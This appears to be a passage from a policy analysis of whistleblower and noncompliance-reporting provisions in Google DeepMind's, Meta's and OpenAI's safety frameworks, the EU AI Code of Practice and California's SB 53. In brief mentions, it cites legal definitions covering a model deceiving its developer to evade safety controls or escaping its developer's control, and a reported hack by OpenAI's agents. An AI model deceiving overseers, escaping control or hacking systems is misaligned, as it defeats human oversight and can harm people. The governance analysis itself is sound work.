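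The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave staff little to report, because it mostly stated aims. The company aimed to put the framework into practice by early 2025. It was also "aiming" to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and whenever their effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with data and better algorithms, had grown sixfold. An employee could have noticed a late test but would have had only a weak basis for a complaint. The framework had no governance section, and the company said only that it was exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a warning threshold.

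In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that could approve its plans for a model nearing a dangerous capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. The company did not explain how to reach this council or whether it took reports from staff, though an employee who had seen a breach could reasonably have guessed that the council should hear about it.

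Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, released in September, no longer names the three governance bodies and gives release decisions to a governance function that it does not identify. It adds an assessment of the company's own adherence every year, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has been "materially undermined". A staff report would be an obvious source of such grounds, but the company set out no way for one to reach the people doing the assessment.

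The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is three sentences long. Google says that it has clearly allocated responsibility for risks and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures", which probably means that a reviewer can refer a problem to more senior staff. Nothing in the section suggests that an employee outside the review could start the process.

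*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, called the section thin. The reviewer noted that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Reports of noncompliance would often begin with such disagreements.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it may be the unidentified governance function. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, as a source of advice on long-term questions. It does not describe either body as taking reports from staff, though someone with a complaint about the forum might want to take it to the directors on the council.

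### How a breach at Google might come to light

Under version 3.1, a breach is most likely to come to light in the review before a release or the yearly assessment of adherence, but both could miss that a step was skipped.

Google checks updated versions of a model after post-training to see whether their abilities have grown materially, which helps determine whether the new version needs a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. If a team skips this check, nothing may prompt the full assessment, and reviewers might not see that anything is missing. An engineer on the team would know that the check was skipped.

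Google could answer some staff reports of weak security by pointing to its own discretion. It recommends a level of security for models that reach each critical threshold, but it can accept less if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better. To prove noncompliance, an employee who found security below the recommended level would have to show that nobody had made that judgement, which is hard to do from outside the review.

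### Google's code of conduct

Google's Code of Conduct asks staff to raise suspected violations of the code or of other company policies. They can report to a manager, human resources, the ethics team or a helpline, and the code bans retaliation against people who do.

It would therefore matter whether the Frontier Safety Framework counts as a company policy. Google's usage is ambiguous. Its progress report discusses "Policies and Frameworks" under one heading, but describes the policies as protections against harmful outputs and misuse, and the frameworks as a way to manage newer risks from frontier models. The GovAI reviewer pointed out that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", which makes it slightly easier to argue that the framework binds the whole company.

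An ethics officer would probably accept a report that a team had skipped a required assessment. A report that Google had accepted too much risk would be easier to dismiss as a disagreement about judgement. Microsoft avoids most of this uncertainty with one sentence inviting staff to raise concerns about its framework through existing channels, and Google could do the same.

The law may also help. Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance framework, according to the GovAI reviewer, who tentatively welcomed this. If Google also relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, breaking it could be unlawful, and a breach of the law would be much harder to treat as outside a helpline's scope.

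Google's published accounts of its updates do not explain why the framework has no clause on staff reports. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes version 3.0 as covering more risks and refining how Google assesses them. The change log for version 3.1 mentions a new description of the governance structure but does not explain why that description is short. The closest thing to an explanation is a general statement that the framework complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices. Google may think its company-wide helpline makes a separate clause redundant, but the statement is about other kinds of risk and does not mention staff.

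### Meta's first framework

In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) gave the release decision to "a leadership team" whose members it did not name. Research and product teams reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards, with other reviewers "as needed". The leaders then either approved the release or asked for more testing or stronger safeguards. The governance section did not mention employees raising concerns, and METR found no passage about this in Meta's framework in December 2025.

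Meta emphasized openness more, arguing that releasing its models' weights promoted accountability and let the wider community assess what the models could do. Outsiders with the weights can find a dangerous ability that Meta missed, but they cannot see whether Meta assessed the risks itself before the release. Meta also cannot withdraw the weights once they are out.

An employee would also have struggled to identify a missing test, because Meta had no fixed set of evaluations for every model and chose them according to the model's abilities and the latest research. Meta had a firmer rule for the most dangerous models. It promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attack scenarios Meta had identified, so an employee who thought Meta should have stopped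 would first have had to show that the model met this condition.

### The clause in Meta's second version

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the retitled second version of its earlier framework, says that the company maintains a "comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy" and is developing further protocols for reports of noncompliance with the framework.

| Part | Meta's planned protocol |
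|---|---|
| What staff can report | Noncompliance with the framework, and any specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk |
| Who can report | Employees |
| Who receives the report | Internal channels first. Every report ends up with two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and with the internal governance function. |
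| Anonymity | Employees can report confidentially and, if they choose, anonymously |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised to employees who report noncompliance in good faith or decline to take part in unlawful conduct |
| Investigation and feedback | Regular updates to the reporter on the status of the report and any steps to resolve it. No explicit promise to investigate. |
| Escalation and disclosure | No promise to tell the board or the public about reports |

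Meta's planned protocol is better than the other developers' clauses in one respect, because Meta is the only developer that promises in its framework to tell reporters what happened to their report.

The weakest part of Meta's reporting process is that every report would eventually reach both the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign each model its risk threshold and decide whether it can be deployed, and they are among the people an employee is most likely to accuse of noncompliance. Meta describes no alternative for complaints about their conduct, whereas Anthropic guarantees that at least one recipient of a complaint about its Responsible Scaling Officer is a board member.

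Staff reports at Meta also go to the internal governance function, which should help because that team reviews Meta's risk management and oversees product teams' compliance. If the two executives ignored a report, the governance team would still have seen it. However, Meta doesn't specify which of the three recipients must act. Its board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general but has no stated right to see staff reports.

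The protection from retaliation also has a gap. Staff can report a danger to the public under the planned protocol, but Meta explicitly promises protection only for reporting noncompliance and for refusing unlawful conduct. An employee who warned of a serious danger when no rule had been broken would not be explicitly covered and might have to rely on the law. Meta's phrase "specific and substantial danger" also appears in SB 53, which suggests Meta drafted the clause with California in mind.

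An employee who refused to skip a test the framework requires could be in a similar position, because the promise would cover the refusal only if skipping the test was also unlawful. OpenAI's policy is broader because it also protects people who refuse to take part in an intentional breach of its AI safety policies.

### What Meta staff could report

The second version of Meta's framework gives staff more to report than the first. It adds loss of control to the catastrophic risks it covers, and its thresholds now depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack or other dangerous scenario, a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release, covering the model's risks, test results and safeguards. Each report must disclose known issues that could make the safety tests a poor guide to real risks.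 A researcher who knew of such an issue and did not find it in the published report would have a clear case of noncompliance.

The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, funding and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment. A testing team that could not get the computing power it needed could report this as noncompliance, whereas under many frameworks the shortage would be only a budget complaint. The report would go to the Chief AI Officer, who is also responsible for providing those resources.

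Other rules are harder to apply. Meta still has no fixed set of evaluations. It also gives the release decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director in one place, but requires the Chief AI Officer's approval in another. If the Director approved a model alone, an employee could call it a breach and the Director could cite the first passage.

### Meta's existing channels

Until Meta finishes the protocol, staff rely on its whistleblower and complaint policy and its Code of Conduct, in which Meta asks staff to report suspected violations and bans retaliation. It is unclear whether the protocol is now in use.

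Meta did not explain why it needed further protocols when it already had a policy it considered comprehensive. It may have concluded that the policy did not clearly cover breaches of a voluntary framework, or it may have wanted reports to go to people who understood model testing. In the meantime, staff have a modest argument that they can use the older policy, because Meta now treats noncompliance with the framework as something employees should be able to report. It would therefore be awkward to reject such a complaint as out of scope. The argument is weaker for protection from retaliation, which Meta has tied to a protocol it had not yet finished.

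## Staff reporting in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The provisions on staff reporting are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

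Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. The European Commission lists 21 such signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, although Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines.

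### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It already had a provision on whistleblowing. Many commenters wanted the Code to restate the main duties in the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU law.

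The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in December 2024, made whistleblowing protection a separate commitment. Signatories with more than 50 employees would set up secure, confidential channels for written and spoken reports. An impartial person or department would acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Signatories would also protect reporters from all forms of retaliation and tell them about any whistleblowing mailbox that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most advanced models, might create.

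The drafters added six possible performance indicators, including an anonymous internal channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, and records of AI-related reports by type of concern and of how quickly the company responded. These indicators came closer than any other wording in the Code's history to what an engineer would need to report a skipped safety test, because they included a channel for that kind of concern.

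In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed most of this. It kept a separate commitment but reduced it to one sentence. Signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or national authorities. They would also tell workers at least once a year about the AI Office's mailbox, "if such a mailbox exists". The commitment no longer mentioned internal channels, an impartial recipient or deadlines for a reply.

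The final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments for the most advanced models, down from 16, and protection from retaliation no longer has its own. It is now the last of seven examples under Measure 8.3, on healthy risk culture. The yearly notice is another example but now covers the company's own whistleblower policy, and the promise to tell staff about an AI Office mailbox has been dropped.

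The risk culture provisions, by contrast, became firmer. The second draft, from December, only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by rewarding staff who flagged risks internally. The third draft made this a commitment, and the final text kept it. The final text includes staff reporting only as an example of how to fulfil that commitment.

| Part | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
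|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Breaches of the AI Act. A possible indicator adds concerns about models with systemic risk. | Information about systemic risks | Concerns and information about systemic risks. No mention of breaches of the company's framework. |
| Who can report | People the Directive covers | Any worker | Staff, and for reports to authorities any person who learned the information through work for the company |
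| Who receives the report | An impartial person or department, or outside authorities | The AI Office or national authorities | Internal channels, with no named recipient, or the competent authorities |
| Anonymity | Confidential channels. Anonymous ones are a possible indicator. | Not mentioned | Mentioned only for staff surveys |
| Protection from retaliation | A commitment covering all forms of retaliation | A commitment covering reports to authorities | An example covering reports to authorities |
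| Investigation and feedback | Acknowledgement in seven days and feedback in three months | Not mentioned | An example says that companies act on reports "appropriately". No feedback. |
| Escalation and disclosure | Records of reports as a possible indicator. No route to the board. | Not mentioned | None for staff reports |

### Requirements and examples in the final text

Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.3, which covers risk culture, contains two requirements followed by seven "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or".

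| Item in Measure 8.3 | Status | Does it cover breaches of the company's own framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a healthy risk culture | Requirement | Not expressly |
| Ensure that those who manage systemic risk take a reasoned and balanced approach | Requirement | Not expressly |
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | Example | It helps staff recognise a breach but gives them no way to report one |
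| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Example | Only where the breach is part of such a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Example | No |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Example | The concerns are about systemic risks |
| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on reports | Example | Possibly, since the text does not limit the subject of reports |
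| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | Example | Only if the company's policy does |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Example | Only where the breach reveals something about systemic risk |

A signatory could therefore leave out the yearly notice and still argue that it had met Measure 8.3, perhaps by pointing to good survey results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats the notice as one example of how a provider might foster a healthy risk culture.

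The wording gives signatories no guarantee either. Under Measure 8.1, on defining responsibilities, a company that follows a set list of arrangements can presume it has complied, but Measure 8.3 has no such presumption. The AI Office could accept a company that matches two of the examples, or question one that matches six if the evidence suggests staff are afraid to speak. This flexibility makes some sense because culture is hard to reduce to a checklist, but it leaves employees with no specific sentence to cite when the company does not act on a report.

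Some of the examples in the final text are better than the indicators they replaced. The December 2024 indicators were documents, such as a written policy and evidence of training, which a company can produce even if no one trusts the system. The final examples concern whether staff know about the channels and use them, which matters more. However, "actively used" is hard to judge without a figure, and the Code gives no method for interpreting a year without reports.

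The Code's example on retaliation protects "any person" with information from work they did for the signatory, so it should cover contractors and former employees, whom Microsoft's framework does not mention. It also counts negative evaluations and hostile work environments as retaliation. OpenAI's policy excludes performance management from its definition of retaliation, so the Code's wording would better support a reporter who received a poor review.

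The example is narrow in two other respects. The person must have given information about systemic risks, with reasonable grounds to believe it true, and the information must have gone to the authorities. The text refers to people "publishing or providing information", and one could read "publishing" as covering disclosure to the press, but the words "to competent authorities" follow soon after and seem to limit both verbs. An employee who told only their manager falls outside the example and would have to rely on the general requirement to promote a healthy risk culture, or on the company's own policy.

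### Breaches of the signatory's own framework

None of the examples refers to a company breaking its own framework. The Code deals with that in Commitment 1, which requires each signatory to adopt a framework, implement it and keep it up to date.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months after it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework "has been or will be materially undermined". The assessment must cover any instances of non-adherence since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. If these point to future lapses, the signatory must also plan a fix.

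The drafters restored this requirement to look for past noncompliance only in the final text. The second draft included an adherence assessment six months after a model's release. According to the European Commission's notes on the changes, the drafters removed it from the third draft, published in March 2025, after providers complained that the second draft's assessments would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. Companies instead had to assess whether there was strong reason to believe that they would follow their frameworks over the next year, which they could do without admitting any past failures.

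The drafters did not connect this duty to staff reports. The staff whom Measure 8.3 is meant to encourage to speak up could tell the assessors what is missing from the records, but signatories do not have to ask them or collect their reports for the assessment. Signatories also do not have to tell staff what the assessment found.

Under Measure 8.1, a company that wants to benefit from the presumption of compliance must make at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive must not also run research or product development. This executive would be a good recipient for staff reports, certainly better than a leader who had approved the release in question. The Code lets each company decide whether reports go to this executive.

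A company's framework under the Code may be separate from its voluntary framework, like the EU compliance framework that OpenAI has summarised publicly. Breaking a rule in the voluntary framework would then matter under the Code only if the compliance framework contained the same rule.

### Arguments over the stronger drafts

The clearest public objection to the cuts came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society. After the third draft, its director, Gaia Marcus, said that the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft and that the whistleblower protections were "seemingly stripped back". She worried that the Code mostly drew on what companies already did, which would make it useful for compliance but weak at raising standards. However, she welcomed the third draft's tighter rules on outside assessment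 and thought that later updates could strengthen the Code.

Opponents' public arguments were mostly about matters other than whistleblowing. Providers complained about the paperwork for framework assessments. When Meta refused to sign, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Neither complaint singles out the staff provisions, so neither should be treated as the reason for the changes.

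The drafters explained some of the changes. They wanted a simpler Code and removed performance indicators throughout, saying in several places that companies could meet a target without serving its purpose. That concern is fair for percentage targets but applies less well to an anonymous channel for AI concerns, because a company either has one or does not.

A better argument for the cuts is that much of the second draft repeated existing law. Companies covered by the Whistleblower Directive must follow it whether or not the Code mentions it, and the seven-day and three-month deadlines came from the Directive. If that was the drafters' reasoning, the cuts matter for the people and subjects that the law does not cover, and AI developers may have quite a few of both.

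### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Samwald and colleagues state in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive. So an employee who can show that their report concerns an infringement may have legal rights much more specific than anything in the Code.

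A company that breaches its own framework may also infringe the Act, but does not do so automatically. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A signatory relies on the Code to show that it does so, and Measure 1.2 commits it to carry out the processes in its framework. A signatory that skips one of those processes has departed from the Code and may have failed to assess a risk as Article 55 requires. The company could reply that it met Article 55 in another way, since neither following the Code nor departing from it is conclusive evidence of whether a company complied with the Act.

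The employee's case is strongest when the company skipped its only check on a serious risk, such as the sole test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. It is much weaker when a report was late or a document contained an error. Employees at a company that has not signed the Code must argue directly from the Act.

The Directive is also limited geographically, because it takes effect through the national laws of EU member states. Those laws may not cover an engineer employed in San Francisco. The Code's example on retaliation covers any person who worked for the signatory, regardless of location. If it had remained a commitment, it would have given that engineer protection that the Directive might not.

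The mailbox that the drafters anticipated now exists in some form. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to it. By then the Code no longer asked signatories to tell their staff about such a channel, so employees might have to find the tool on their own. Under Measure 9.1, however, signatories must tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties about any direct channels available for reporting serious incidents.

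A company's yearly notice could close this gap if the company added one sentence to its whistleblower policy listing the AI Office among the outside recipients.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and new models released from then on had to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

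The most useful of these powers for staff reporting is the power to request information. Signatories must keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on reducing systemic risk, and show them to the AI Office if it asks. According to the Code's glossary, these include the governance measures under Commitment 8, so the AI Office could ask a signatory how staff raise concerns, how many reports it received and what it did about them. A company without records would struggle to show that its reporting channels were in use.

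Such a request would probably have to start from some sign of a problem, and a report through the AI Office's own tool is one of the more likely sources. Staff reports could also help the AI Office check whether a signatory follows the unredacted framework it must submit.

The penalties fit staff reporting less well. A recall makes sense if a model is dangerous, but it is poorly suited to a case where a manager punished a colleague for speaking up. Retaliation would be good evidence to the AI Office that a company's risk culture was unhealthy, but a dismissed employee would need the Directive, national law or the courts, rather than the Code, to get their job back.

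### How signatories have applied the measure

There is little evidence of what signatories have done about Measure 8.3. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites the measure's examples as a benchmark in its review of companies' records. It reported no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the institute's previous index in summer 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but an outsider would not hear about an employee who was quietly passed over for promotion or who decided not to report. The institute also credited Anthropic with publicly renouncing non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, a year before the Code was final.

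Other changes at the signatories may also reflect the Code's influence. Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its framework in December 2025, five months after the final Code suggested that companies put their whistleblower policies on their websites. Microsoft's Trust Code course, which its framework has mentioned since February 2026, resembles the yearly notice, but Microsoft did not link the two. California's law was another likely influence on both companies. The Code can't explain OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI published in 2024.

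Google's framework is better evidence of the Code's influence. In September 2025, Google added a yearly assessment of adherence that has the same trigger for an early review as Measure 1.3, including the words "materially undermined". Google took nothing comparable from Measure 8.3. This is roughly what one would expect if Google consulted the Code while drafting, since Measure 1.3 is a requirement and Measure 8.3 is mostly examples.

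xAI had already signed the chapter that contains Measure 8.3 when it deleted its promise of anonymous internal reporting in June 2026. The deletion does not clearly break the Code, because a working internal channel would count in xAI's favour even if no public document mentioned it. The anonymous channels that xAI still mentions, as a possible part of monitoring after release, resemble a different part of the Code's third draft, where the drafters listed such channels beside bug bounties and user feedback as ways to watch a model on the market.

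Meta, which refused to sign the Code, now plans to give people who report noncompliance regular updates on what happens to their reports. The Code does not require signatories to do this.

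## California's reporting law and the compliance frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires much of what the EU's drafters removed from their Code. The largest AI developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report that the company has broken its own published framework, and must update the reporter every month. These duties apply whether or not the framework mentions staff reports.

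### The duty to follow a published framework

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, which are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer in late January 2026. Anthropic treats itself as covered, and xAI probably became a large developer when SpaceX bought it, because SpaceX's revenue now counts toward the threshold.

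The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

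The statute lists ten subjects the framework must describe, such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. Staff reporting is not on the list. The nearest item is "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows the rest of the framework, and a company could describe these practices without mentioning employees.

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

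### The internal process and who can use it

The whistleblower rules are in a different part of state law, the Labor Code. They mainly concern "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

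It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who runs biological-weapons tests almost certainly qualifies, but a product manager who learns in a launch meeting that nobody ran those tests probably does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

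A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

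The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but the statute does not forbid this. The statute also does not require an alternative recipient, although Anthropic requires one for complaints about its RSO.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. Suppose an engineer finds an empty results folder and sincerely concludes that a team skipped a test, when a quick search would have turned up the results elsewhere. She could report this anonymously, but if her manager worked out who she was and punished her, she might have no claim under this part of the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out this mismatch and adds that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify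 anonymous reporters.

An employee who meets the test has a fairly strong position in court. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award her legal fees if she wins. Individuals can bring these cases themselves (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but they cannot sue a developer merely for breaking its framework.

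The fines for retaliation are much smaller than those for violating a framework. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The $1 million penalty applies to a set list of failures, which on a plain reading includes neither retaliation nor the lack of an internal reporting process.

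Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through a notice at work or in writing once a year. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. The summary will not cover reports made only within a company.

These rules fill some gaps in the company policies. Anthropic doesn't promise in the RSP to tell reporters the outcome, but a covered employee who anonymously reports a breach of the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53 is entitled to monthly updates. OpenAI sets no timetable for reviewing AI safety concerns, but the law sets one if the concern is a breach of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, and the law's wording implies that the company is investigating.

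### How noncompliance becomes a protected report

In 2025, before SB 53 passed, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework. This would create "a clear legal violation", so that existing whistleblower protections could apply.

The Legislature went further than that proposal by making noncompliance itself a violation. Under SB 53, an engineer who sees a colleague skip a test that the published framework requires has a violation to report. If the law banned only lies, the engineer might have nothing to report until the company claimed to have run the test.

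If a company publishes a framework that requires a test, state law requires the company to comply with that framework. An employee who reports that the test was skipped is therefore reporting a violation of state law, and does not have to show that anyone was in danger. Skipping the test can be a violation even if the model is harmless.

Lawmakers and companies seem to have understood the law as covering reports of noncompliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as protecting employees who report "certain risks or noncompliance". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed protection for reports of violations among the benefits and said developers would face monetary penalties over the commitments in their frameworks.

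Employees outside the group covered by SB 53 also have legal protection when they report a suspected violation of law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bans retaliation against any employee who reports one to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. The product manager from the launch meeting could therefore report the missing test with legal protection, even though she might have no right to use the anonymous internal process.

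Whether a practice violates a company's framework depends largely on how firmly the company worded its rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "restricted egress by default" among its security measures, so models normally run with limited access to outside networks. An engineer who found a training run with open internet access could argue that OpenAI had broken the framework. OpenAI could answer that "by default" allows exceptions, and the engineer would need reasonable cause to think that nobody had approved one.

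### Where the protection stops

Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations but not warnings about a danger that breaks no law. Neither provision protects an employee outside the covered group who thinks a model is too risky to release even though the company has followed every rule. Contractors are worse off, because California's protections apply to employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

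SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and kept the RSP voluntary, so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP probably does not violate SB 53.

An employee might argue otherwise in two ways. The first is that the RSP fits the Act's definition of a framework, which covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that the RSP may serve some regulatory requirements, though it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. I expect this argument to fail because Anthropic published a different document to serve as its framework under the Act.

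The better argument is based on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban is not limited to statements about the legal framework. If Anthropic falsely claimed in a Risk Report that it had run a test promised only in the RSP, an employee could report the false statement.

Covered employees can report problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix them. The law doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the press or public, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

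The route for reporting dangers covers only very large risks. The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is below the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee who wanted to report such a break-in would do better to look for a broken rule in the company's framework.

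SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a federal standard would make it illegal to lie about compliance or to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a similar law, skipping a test might no longer be a violation in itself. In October 2026, thezvi quoted AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

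### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has no clause on reporting noncompliance. The table compares it with the law.

| Part | SB 53 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of the Act, including breaches of the published framework | Potential AI safety incidents. No mention of noncompliance. |
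| Who can report | Covered employees. Other employees can report violations under section 1102.5. | Employees, along with users, regulators and the press |
| Who receives the report | The internal process, certain managers and colleagues, the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not stated |
| Anonymity | Required in a large developer's internal process | Not mentioned |
| Protection from retaliation | Required, if the reporter has reasonable cause for the belief | Not mentioned |
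| Investigation and feedback | Monthly updates to the reporter | OpenAI investigates incidents. No promise of feedback. |
| Escalation and disclosure | Officers and directors see reports every quarter. The Attorney General publishes a yearly summary of reports made to the state. | OpenAI reports incidents to authorities where the law requires it. Nothing on staff reports. |

OpenAI lists "employee escalation" as one way it might detect a potential AI safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user feedback. After an alert, OpenAI decides whether the event is an incident and how severe it is, notifies the relevant teams, looks for the root cause and works on a lasting fix. A missing test would enter this process only if someone classed it as an incident. OpenAI says its incident plan has a broad scope but does not give its definition of an incident.

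Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of the framework at least once every 12 months. It also promises to draft and carry out a plan to correct any "non-adherence" it identifies, but only in relation to the EU Code, with no matching promise for California. OpenAI doesn't explain how the reviewers would learn of a breach that left no record, which is when a staff report would be most useful.

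The Preparedness Framework's reporting clause covers violations of that framework, so it only partly fills the gap. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and some rules appear in both, such as the requirement that models go through automated tests before release.

An employee who reports that OpenAI skipped those tests might get a fuller process by citing the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI reviews breaches of the Preparedness Framework as AI safety concerns, but a reported breach of the Frontier Governance Framework is a suspected violation of California law. That looks more like misconduct, which gets a formal investigation. This is an inference from the two documents, and OpenAI's Compliance team might classify the report differently.

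### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major AI company to set out how it would meet SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic also uses the framework to help meet New York's law and the EU Code.

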